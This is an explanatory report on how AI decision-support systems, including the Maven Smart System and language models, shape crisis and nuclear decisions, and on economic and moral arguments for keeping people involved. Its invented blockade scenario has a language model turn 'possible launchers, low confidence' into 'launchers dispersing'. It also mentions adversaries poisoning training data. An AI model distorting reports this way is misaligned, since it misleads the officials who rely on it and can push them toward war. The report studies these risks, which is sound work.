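# Human involvement in AI-assisted strategic decisions during crises

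## What people and AI each do in a crisis decision

An international crisis is a confrontation between states that carries a high risk of war and leaves little time to decide. Leaders in a crisis face strategic decisions, which are choices that can start, widen, limit or end a conflict, such as whether to strike, board a ship, mobilise or negotiate. They rely on information that other people and machines have gathered, and over the past decade artificial intelligence (AI) has taken on a growing part of that work. The AI is usually a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information, or proposes actions, for a person who decides. Some of these systems now contain a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, write reports and give advice.

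The governments that buy this software also promise that people will keep the final say, but how much that final say matters depends on what happened before the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision support for a Georgetown University research centre, opens its summary with his statement.

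### A possible missile launch, stage by stage

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a standoff over a blockade. One state's early-warning satellite detects a burst of heat on the other's coast. It could be an attack, a missile test, a space launch or a sensor fault. The satellite's owner has to decide whether to wait, call its rival, put its forces on higher alert or fire. The crisis is fictional, but the software described below exists or is on order.

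The work starts with collecting data, and human staffs have long been unable to keep up with the volume. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). US early-warning systems already use partly automated tools to detect and track possible launches and leave the interpretation to operators, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The Pentagon wants to automate more. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for software that would combine video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into threat alerts, each with a confidence score. The permitted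 delay is five seconds from the arrival of the data, and preferably two, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). People at this stage cannot look at all the data, but they can choose the sensors, check the labels and look for faults.

Then someone has to interpret the burst of heat. Software can compare its infrared signature with those of known missiles and check the sensor's readings for signs of a malfunction. Agahi lists both uses, as well as a Northrop Grumman program that was in development in 2024 and uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Judging whether a real launch is an attack is harder, because that also depends on politics.

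Suppose, for illustration, that the software raises an alarm for 99 of every 100 attacks and one of every 1,000 harmless events. In quiet times, when perhaps one event in 100,000 is an attack, there will be about 100 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm is right about 1% of the time. In a standoff so tense that one event in 100 is an attack, an alarm from the same software is right about 91% of the time. Interpreting an alarm therefore requires an estimate of how likely the rival was to attack before the alarm. Agahi is concerned that AI systems may lack the political and military context to make this estimate. A regional specialist can provide it, as can a foreign minister who spoke to the other side that afternoon.

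The next step is to draw up options. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that a decision-support system could help a regional commander by highlighting unusual behaviour by an adversary, assessing the risk and suggesting ways to reduce it or to deter. CSIS cites a former technology chief of the Pentagon's Maven programme, who said that language models can help analysts read an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A person can add options to the list, remove them or ask what is missing. This may matter more than it seems, because a leader with four minutes will probably choose from the options listed, and their ranking already reflects a judgement about which risks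 are worth taking.

Official promises mostly concern the authorising stage. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out the US doctrine on nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders, releases or withholds nuclear weapons. The doctrine lists five functions, one of which is "decision-making". This function covers assessment, review and consultation, so even authorisation involves several people. Under a policy of launch on warning, in which a state fires before the incoming missiles land, the whole process may take only minutes. In other crises, Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks.

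The last step is execution, where software is good at turning an approved decision into correctly formatted orders and sending them to the right units. Some automation at this step is decades old. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves once operators switched that mode on. Human crews still carry out orders, and commanders may be able to recall them.

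### Maven and the 20-person targeting cell

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

According to CSIS, Maven's image-recognition models scan live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets. Analysts review the labels. A user can then use a single interface to select a target, compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects. A senior Pentagon official said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly supplied Maven's text functions in the war with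 Iran.

Most accounts of Maven repeat a comparison from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco interviewed current and former members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and watched one of its development exercises. She reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the cell, backed by more than 2,000 staff, that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this in a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The comparison doesn't show whether the 20 made fewer mistakes than the 2,000, or how they would have fared against an enemy who was hiding and shooting back. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the difference in staff numbers as a hundredfold cut in the time that targeting takes.

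Probasco adds that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. A single cell working through them in order would have to make one decision every 3.6 seconds.

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official there credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. These figures measure output, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reported, and the first day's targets included a school.

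### How a tactical error can reach a head of state

Nearly everything public about Maven concerns tactical decisions, such as which vehicle to hit and with which weapon, made after others have decided to go to war. Strategic use is harder to see. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined the planning cycle for air strikes but set aside its first stage, in which commanders turn political guidance into objectives, because they considered it mainly strategic planning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while its use in nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat".

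The two levels share data, however, and Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argues that this creates a less obvious danger. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Small errors at the lower level can therefore have large effects at the top, where people may not know that AI contributed to what they are reading.

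In the blockade scenario, an image-recognition model labelled a column of fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers two days before the alarm. An analyst with several hundred labels to check let the error through. A language model then condensed the week's reports into a page and changed "possible launchers, low confidence" to "launchers dispersing". When the satellite detects a burst of heat, the head of state's advisers recall reports that the rival has been moving its missiles. They have one ambiguous reading and one mistake, which together look like two independent signs of an attack. The mistake has also raised their estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, the number that most affected the result of the calculation above. Every person in this chain was present and did their job. Shanahan would at least require staffs to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text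 or images, in assessments that support nuclear options.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and researchers describe a person's role in an AI-assisted decision with three phrases from the debate about autonomous weapons. A human in the loop must approve an action before it goes ahead. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and engages targets with no further intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, ties all three phrases to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. At a missile-defence battery, an officer would have to press a button before each interceptor launches in the first case, could press a button to hold fire in the second, and would have no part in the launch in the third.

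The directive defines "in the loop" more narrowly than everyday usage does. The term covers weapons that engage only the targets a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 edition includes "fire and forget" missiles among them, so the person's control may end well before impact. US policy also does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. Contrary to a number of news reports, it does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its 2026 edition. The Defense Innovation Unit has requested missile-warning software with alerts that can serve any of the three arrangements.

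These phrases describe where the process needs a person's permission, but not what the person knows, how long they have or whether anyone expects them to say no. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted weapons as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised them so little that the human was in effect out of it. A single decision can also combine all three. In the invented crisis, the head of state is in the loop for the launch order, but nobody was meaningfully in the loop when the trucks were classified as launchers.

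### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Whether a person at one of these points helps depends largely on how they treat the machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues, following earlier research, divide it into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A watch officer who reports an attack because the screen shows one, although the radar is empty, makes an error of commission. Overlooking a real launch because no alarm sounded is an error of omission.

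Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. For example, a commander might act on a hunch that an attack is real and dismiss a correct "sensor fault" message from software with a better record than the staff.

Calibrated reliance means trusting advice in proportion to how often it is right. A calibrated crew acts quickly on a type of alert that has proved correct 19 times in 20, but looks for a second source when the type has proved correct half the time. Better software does not automatically produce calibration. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped checking. Calibration is especially difficult for warnings of nuclear attack,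 because crews can learn how often such alarms are false but have no record of true ones.

### Three claims about human involvement

"Humans will make the decision" can mean several things, and people who agree with one of them often assume the rest.

The claim that humans should decide is moral and political. Shanahan makes it about nuclear weapons, writing that the decision to launch them must remain a distinctly human responsibility. Test results are only indirectly relevant to this claim. Someone could accept that a machine would err less often and still believe that humans should decide, because a person must answer for the deaths.

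Another claim is that humans will remain formally in charge. This is a forecast about laws, institutions and leaders' incentives, and Admiral Cooper's "always" is an example of it. It looks more likely to hold for nuclear launch than for air defence, where machines have been allowed to fire for decades.

The forecast that humans will keep control of nuclear launch does not imply that their involvement will change outcomes or improve them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* finds it unlikely that any government will hand nuclear launch to a machine, but argues that AI is making a nuclear war begun by humans more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise treats human launch authority as a broad principle that means little without operational safeguards. A president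 with sole authority to order a launch could change nothing by approving whatever the briefing recommends, or could make the outcome much worse by overruling a correct report of a sensor fault.

To tell whether human involvement helps, evaluators need to know what would have happened if people had simply followed the AI's advice, how often people depart from that advice, and whether they are right when they do.

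## The argument that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable

An influential argument that human roles will last comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, a Brookings Institution essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) reason that AI makes one part of a decision cheap and so makes other parts more valuable. Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay is a scholar of international relations and a former US Navy intelligence officer. They developed the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in *International Security*. In both texts, they conclude that the more a military relies on AI, the more important its people become.

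### Four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay assume that a decision needs data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting what a rival will do. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters. In the blockade scenario, the satellite reading is data, the estimate that an attack is under way is a prediction, and the order to wait or fire is the action. The head of state uses judgment to decide how much worse it would be to fire at a rival who had not attacked than to wait while real missiles were in flight.

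Goldfarb and Lindsay's next premise is that machine learning has made prediction better, faster and cheaper but has not done the same for judgment. They then apply a rule from the economics of technology, that when the price of a good falls, people buy more of its complements, as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. Data and judgment are complements of prediction because every new prediction requires data, and someone has to decide what to predict and what to do about the result. They see the same pattern in military history. Engines and artillery took over much of the movement and firing, and later satellites and sensors took over much of the observing. As this happened, armed forces often needed more people for other work, such as making sense of what the sensors collected.

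The last premise is that data and clear judgment are both scarce in war. An enemy hides its forces and plants false information. Governments, allies and armed services disagree about what a war is for and what sacrifices it justifies. A government in a blockade has neither the data nor the agreed aim of a navy's supply office, which can learn from years of orders and needs to deliver spare parts on time.

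### The threshold for acting

Lindsay uses an umbrella to explain the difference between prediction and judgment in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Software can give the probability of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) supplies the formal theory, with the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The choice is easy if the bank is certain that the payment is legitimate or certain that it is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also has to know how costly it is to refuse a legitimate payment and to approve a fraudulent one.

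A leader who has to decide whether to respond to a possible attack is in the same position, and the two costs lead to an exact rule. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, given all the evidence. Let L_miss be the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real, and L_false the extra harm from responding if it is not. Waiting has an expected loss of p × L_miss, and responding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false. Responding is the better choice when

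p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (L_false + L_miss) > L_false. The leader should therefore respond only if p is above the threshold

p* = L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

Suppose that two leaders see the same alarm, accept the same estimate of a 95% chance of attack, and agree about what would follow from each choice. The first thinks a false response would be nine times as bad as a missed attack. Her threshold for responding is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, so she responds. The second gives more weight to deaths in the rival's population and thinks a false response would be 49 times as bad. His threshold is 49 / (49 + 1), or 98%, so he waits. If a missed attack counts as one unit of loss, waiting has an expected loss of 0.95 for both leaders, while responding has an expected loss of 0.45 for her and 2.45 for him. Each leader makes the right choice by their own values.

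A better predictor would change p but not p*. If a radar then tracked incoming missiles and the estimate rose to 99%, both leaders would respond, while if it found nothing and the estimate fell to 40%, both would wait. In either case, their thresholds would still be 90% and 98%. Software can help estimate some of the facts behind the losses, such as how many of a state's own missiles would survive a first strike. But no estimate of casualties can determine how much a foreign death should count relative to a death at home.

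The formula also shows a weakness in the argument. The two leaders choose differently only when p lies between 90% and 98%. If software pushed almost every estimate close to 0% or 100%, they would rarely disagree about whether to respond, and their judgment would determine the choice less often. So cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable only while considerable uncertainty remains, as it probably will in most crises.

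Agrawal and colleagues find other limits in their model, where working out the payoffs takes time. If it takes too long to be worth the delay, the decision-maker falls back on a safe default and a better prediction adds nothing. If it is quick enough to do for every situation beforehand, a prediction only saves some of that thinking, and prediction and judgment become substitutes. Between these extremes, they are complements. By this reasoning, a leader with four minutes to decide may gain little from an excellent warning system unless they have thought about the losses before the alarm.

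### Where machines can replace people

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over many military tasks. Full automation becomes feasible when data are plentiful and someone can specify the judgment in advance. Lindsay expresses this as a rule, "if X then Y". The designers must know what to do whenever X occurs, and must have enough examples to tell X from everything else. The mining company Rio Tinto comes close to full automation with its self-driving trucks, which Georgia Tech highlighted in its account of the 2022 article. Maps and traffic data are abundant, and people have little to do unless there is an obstacle or a closed road.

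The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by these two conditions:

| Data | Judgment | What the authors expect | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Clearly defined | Machines have the advantage | Logistics and administration |
| Sparse | Clearly defined | Automation is risky | Targeting errors |
| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines work together | Intelligence and planning |
| Sparse | Difficult | People have the advantage | Strategy and command |

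An order to fire whenever the estimate exceeds 98% would belong in the second row. The rule is easy to write, but there are no data on real nuclear attacks to show what one looks like.

In *War Is from Mars*, Lindsay also compares war with a published list of eight conditions that favour machine learning, including large sets of past examples, clear feedback and a problem that changes slowly. He thinks only one of the eight, a tolerance for error, is easier to meet in war, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss. That tolerance may not extend to nuclear operations. Part of the list is out of date, because it requires tasks that don't involve long chains of reasoning or common sense, and language models now handle many tasks that demand both.

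Lindsay applied the theory to the war with Iran in a March 2026 article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished. He wrote that Maven and Claude sort information and propose targets, but people decide what to predict and how to use the predictions. He also discussed Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system used in Gaza, and argued that lax rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths than automation bias did. Rules of engagement are judgments that commanders make in advance about acceptable harm, so the same software can have very different results under different rules. This fits the theory well, although Lindsay gives no figures to separate the effect of the rules from that of automation bias.

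The 20-person Maven cell shows that human judgment can become more important even as fewer people exercise it, although Lindsay points out that a great many others keep such systems running. Each member of the cell has more influence over the result than anyone in its far larger predecessor had, and fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect hard judgments to spread down the ranks, to junior personnel who will have to weigh political consequences and question the data. But they expect decisions to concentrate at the top where leaders can write their judgments down in advance, because one person's choice can then govern thousands of cases.

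### What adversaries will attack

If an AI-equipped force depends on data and judgment, its enemies have a reason to attack both. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that adversaries will poison the data used to train AI systems, spread more disinformation and invent tactics that the training data do not include. They also predict that adversaries will try to make judgment harder by presenting morally fraught targets, dividing alliances and disputing the legitimacy of force. They think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, although many writers expect it to make wars faster.

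Under the threshold rule, an adversary can use deceptive data to change the estimated probability, p, or put pressure on judgment to change the threshold for responding, p*. A rival that moves its missile launchers every week for months can lower the alarm that such movements cause, then use the same movements to prepare a real strike. Placing launchers beside a hospital raises p* by making a mistaken response more harmful, and a public threat of massive retaliation has the same effect. If members of a coalition have different thresholds, an adversary may also split them by producing evidence that is strong enough for one government but too weak for another.

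Adversaries were deceiving automated systems well before modern AI. Lindsay recalls that Vietnamese decoys often misled Igloo White, a US programme that fed intelligence into a central computer to direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, adds that AI is worsening the problem by producing deepfakes and other disinformation in bulk. He also notes that governments react to one another's forecasts. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a rival that learns its attack is expected may change the date.

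Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, argues that AI systems trained on past wars and existing doctrine can generate unlikely scenarios, but that staffs that value efficiency put those scenarios in annexes that decision-makers never read. An adversary could then surprise a government with an attack that was among the scenarios its software had generated. Better prediction would not fix this, because the staff would have misjudged what deserved a leader's attention.

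### Whether crises are too rare to learn from

The claim that AI lacks data for strategic decisions has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that there are too few past cases to check the software's accuracy. For the two leaders above, it matters whether a 95% estimate is really 95% or 98%. An evaluator would need roughly 250 comparable cases to tell a system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time, at conventional levels of statistical confidence. No government has data on 250 comparable nuclear crises. Tests therefore cannot show how well software estimates a government's intention to attack, although they can show how well it recognises a rocket's heat signature, for which data exist.

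The weak version of the argument is that AI will fail in a new crisis because it learned from old ones. Brenner's main example is Cuba in 1962. The United States flew no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about the risk. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. Brenner says that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error. He may be right, but the example doesn't show that people would do better, since human analysts made the error.

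When data are scarce, people's predictions are not obviously better than AI's, and confident estimates from either deserve distrust. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an assessment of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Officials who say 95% when they should say 80% would push both leaders in the example towards war.

In *AI Command and Staff* (2026), Wilcox and Metcalf try to show a specifically human advantage. They argue that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent, and they report a July 2025 student exercise in which US Army strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the language model nor the students raised the question of Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. One omission that the students also made cannot establish what machines are unable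 to do. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model they used, GPT-4o, is now old.

The theory behind the argument even contains a case for automating the rarest decisions. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines could handle common situations, because people know the best action in each. They suggest that machines could also handle the most obscure situations, where nobody can predict what is happening. The best available policy there may be a simple default that a machine can follow, such as never firing on evidence from a single sensor. People would then apply judgment mainly to situations between these extremes. This conflicts with the last row of the table, although Goldfarb helped to write both texts. One way to reconcile them is for people to choose the default and decide when to abandon it, while the machine follows it.

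### Writing judgment down or learning it from people

The threshold formula makes judgment look easy to automate, because a few lines of code can apply p* once a leader has set it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes growing agreement in international talks on autonomous weapons that people may similarly exercise the required judgment before deployment.

But the losses from each kind of error change during a crisis. Suppose the first leader wrote her 90% threshold into the software last year. This afternoon her foreign minister reports that the rival has offered to settle the dispute. A false response would now also destroy the chance of a settlement, so she judges it 49 times as bad as a missed attack. Her threshold should be 98%, but the software still uses 90%. She could add a rule for settlement offers, but the next crisis may involve something else that nobody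 listed. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare such cases to illnesses like diabetes, where the right treatment varies so much between patients that a doctor has to see the prediction and decide.

Developers could train software on people's choices instead of writing rules. In a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb accepted that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgment, but he named three obstacles. There may never be enough data on the judgment in question, people's preferences change, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The newsletter Every is training an AI copy editor on one editor's past suggestions and has a record of 30,027 edits, according to its article *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026). A head of state, by contrast, might face only two or three grave crises in a career.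 Developers could ask the leader about thousands of imaginary crises, but people may answer differently when no lives depend on the answer.

### Whether language models already exercise judgment

Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 that only people could work out payoffs, reasoning that AI could not infer a person's values beyond simple experiments. Language models now compare options and write plans that explain which risks to accept. In experiments for *The Prompt War* (2025), domestic support and the probability of victory were the strongest predictors of whether AI models chose to intervene militarily, so the models' choices gave some factors more weight than others.

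Erskine and Miller (2026) reply in *Computer says, “war”* that this is imitation. They argue that language models generate text by statistical inference and do not deliberate, seek the truth or understand what they write. They worry that leaders who mistake the imitation for real judgment will defer to it. Lindsay likewise holds that people have preferences and commitments about the world, and that AI systems intrinsically do not.

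The economic argument may not depend on who is right about understanding. A model that recommends a strike at 95% and advises waiting at 85% behaves as if it had a threshold between the two. A government could find that threshold by giving the model the same crisis many times with different probabilities. The more serious concern is that no leader chose the threshold. Goldfarb said on the podcast that an organisation that chooses an AI vendor is delegating to that vendor its understanding of what matters. He advises organisations to work out their aims before they talk to a vendor, who will otherwise persuade them to adopt the vendor's aims.

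People build some judgments into the software well before anyone asks it for a recommendation. If a warning system alerts the watch officer only above 70% confidence, someone chose that threshold. James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will become increasingly blurred. He goes further than Goldfarb and Lindsay and doubts that AI can reliably complement human strategic thinking at all. His argument about the blurred line is persuasive even for readers who reject the rest. In the blockade scenario, omitting "low confidence" from the language model's summary was in effect a judgment that the uncertainty did not matter.

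### Strategies that commanders cannot understand

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, a person receives a prediction and decides what to do with it. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect commanders to receive whole strategies instead, some of them brilliant and incomprehensible. Their example is General Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Grant left his supply lines behind, and General William Sherman carried out his part of the plan even though he thought it would fail. The plan succeeded. Hill and Blair also cite a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which experts took for a mistake until it proved pivotal. They argue that the more creative an AI strategy is, the less a commander will understand it. Commanders would then have to carry out plans they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who does so.

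Go is a poor guide to this, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a program can play millions of games. Sherman also knew Grant and his record, which gave him reasons for trust that a commander would lack with a new AI system. Hill and Blair propose to build trust by having several independently developed AIs examine the same problem. If the AIs agree, the plan goes to the commander; otherwise, people investigate. This could catch faults peculiar to one system, but models trained on similar material may make the same mistake. Brenner thinks consensus among a government's AI systems would make surprise more likely.

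Cross-checking also tests only part of the decision. Five systems could correctly agree that a plan will break the blockade, but the losses could still outweigh the benefit. A commander who knows the plan's likely results and risks can judge whether it is worth carrying out, even without understanding why it works. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly argues that experienced people can judge an opaque system and the situation around it without seeing inside. This position fails if the plan's results are as unclear as the system's reasoning. A person's approval adds nothing if they cannot tell what the plan puts at risk, because they cannot weigh the possible losses.

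Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that such strategies are near, since the models in their exercises had trouble with calculation, geography and long-term memory. Another of their games suggests that people will defer to AI even when its plans are far from brilliant. In July 2025, a team in a US Army War College game asked GPT-4o for a plan, and the one it produced ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into play, the team realised that the plan was flawed. The flaw was easy to understand, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." People may not exercise judgment even when it becomes more valuable, though this example involves only one team and an old model.

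### The human roles that remain

How long people keep a role depends on whether it requires judgment or a kind of prediction that they currently do better than software. Many of the skills governments value in experienced advisers may be prediction. One of the podcast's hosts asked Goldfarb about the umbrellas that protesters carried in Hong Kong. Software that had learned to associate umbrellas with rain would misread the crowd, and the host suggested that recognising a new context is a human skill. Goldfarb disagreed and called the mistake a prediction failure. By the same reasoning, a regional specialist who realises that a rival's exercise differs from earlier ones is making a better prediction, and better software could eventually take over that work.

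Goldfarb says that judgment includes deciding how much to spend on avoiding such mistakes and how far to prepare for disasters that no model foresees. In a crisis, this means deciding whether to wait for another satellite pass and how much harm the delay could do. The other host replied that a model may already be able to make this choice, but people would still have to tell it how much harm a minute's delay and a wrong response would each do.

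The most durable human role is therefore deciding what counts as a loss and how heavily to weigh it. Goldfarb argues that as long as machines exist to serve human goals, people will be needed to know what those goals are. None of these authors says when that role will end, and Lindsay asked in 2022 whether some components of judgment can never be automated. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) lists strategic planning among the fields where AI will make experts more productive, but adds that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgment remain scarce. Checking data, spotting anomalies and drafting options are less secure roles, and could shrink as quickly as the software improves.

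Even the durable role does not require a person to be present during a crisis. If a leader chose a threshold last year, and her values and circumstances have not changed since, she has already supplied all the judgment that the formula needs. Software could compare p with p* without her.

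## The argument from responsibility and the power to refuse

The economic argument for human involvement is that people supply something software lacks. Two other arguments would hold even if AI predicted and planned better than people. The first is that somebody must answer for a decision about war or peace, and a machine cannot. The second is that an order is safer if it has to pass through many people, because any of them may refuse it. Both give reasons to worry about a leader who programs her threshold into software and lets it act without her.

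### What answering for a decision requires

Philosophers commonly hold people answerable for a harm they helped to cause only if they knew, or could have known, what was likely to happen and had enough control to prevent it. Porter examines these conditions in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems. Armies, courts and parliaments also require that the person be liable to sanction, meaning that someone can demand an account from them and can punish or dismiss them if they acted badly.

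The head of state in the blockade scenario would know what she is doing only if she learned that the report of "launchers dispersing" began as a low-confidence label. She would also need to be able to wait in order to have a real choice, and that is difficult if her staff have prepared only strikes. Unlike a lieutenant, who can be tried by court martial, she is hard to hold liable to sanction, because few courts can try a head of state and there may be no court left after a nuclear war.

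Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, notes that AI systems can log the information they considered and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people can. He calls this traceability. These logs can supply evidence, but accountability requires a human being who must answer for the consequences.

In the purest version of the argument, *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) holds that a decision by a non-human can itself be an injustice, even when human experts agree that it is right. Where someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the choice. This is harder to apply to war than to a court case, because the people at risk from a strike are mostly foreigners, and it isn't obvious that they would accept a greater chance of death in return for a human decision. Filler similarly argues that if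 a well-constrained AI system would spare more civilians, a commander who prefers a less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent.

### How advice can wear away moral agency

A leader can keep all her formal authority and still stop making moral choices. Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, argues that decision-support systems threaten moral agency, the capacity to weigh right and wrong and act on the result. He names three causes, none of which changes the leader's formal authority: automation bias, over-reliance on the machine's output, and anthropomorphism, which here means treating the software like a colleague with a mind. Johnson concludes that these systems are active participants in a decision and that regarding them as passive tools is a mistake.

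The process can begin well before anyone recommends a strike. An essay from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes how operators keep the authority to decide while an AI system ranks, frames and narrows what they see, and the pace of operations leaves them less time to reflect. Filler, drawing on the work of Toni Erskine, writes that a leader who learns from an AI system that an attack is imminent may feel that the technology has compelled her to strike, even though she has the same authority as before.

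This danger also arises when leaders use the threshold formula. A leader who has thought hard about how much a foreign death matters before comparing p with p* has made a moral choice. A leader who sees "95%" and assumes that so high a number must justify firing has not made that choice, though the two orders would look identical in the records.

In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) worries that leaders will stop asking what they want from a war. A traditional test of a just war is whether it has a reasonable prospect of success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land Russia has seized since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and software cannot estimate the chance of success until someone chooses among these. Renic thinks an AI system would have correctly predicted NATO's swift military victory in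 Libya in 2011, but a question about military victory would not have covered the country's political disintegration afterwards. A careful user could also ask about the aftermath, so the example shows the problem with a narrow question more clearly than it shows a fault in AI.

In an earlier commentary for the European Leadership Network, Johnson warned that trying to give AI a conscience could shift moral responsibility onto technology and hide ethical conflicts without resolving them. His 2025 article nevertheless proposes building ethical considerations into decision-support systems, provided they support human deliberation and do not replace it. That condition is difficult to enforce because a leader can defer to the system's moral advice as easily as to a missile warning.

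### How refusal protects against a bad order

The argument from refusal concerns the people below the leader. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) describes a military as a network in which each level turns a broad order into narrower ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes thousands of instructions to ships, landing craft and gun crews. The network works only if people usually obey, but they have a little room for independent judgment. They may question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. Torges calls this a safety valve because it can stop a mistake or an illegal order at one level from spreading to every level below.

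If a president orders ten squadrons to attack unlawfully, and each squadron commander independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8^10). On average, however, eight squadrons would still attack. Refusal at this rate would probably keep the president from using the whole force, but many people would still be killed. Torges's claim that no single error or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries is therefore too strong. He himself treats nuclear weapons as a case in which a handful of people control overwhelming force.

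If an order passes through five people, any of whom can stop it, and each has the same 20% chance of refusing, a bad order gets through about 33% of the time. That figure assumes the five judge independently. If they all read the same AI summary, and half the time it hides the fault from everyone, the order gets through about 66% of the time. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the reliance on shared models "algorithmic monoculture" and argues that it destroys the diversity of thought that lets people notice what the models miss. Adding a sixth person who reads the same summary would do little to restore that diversity.

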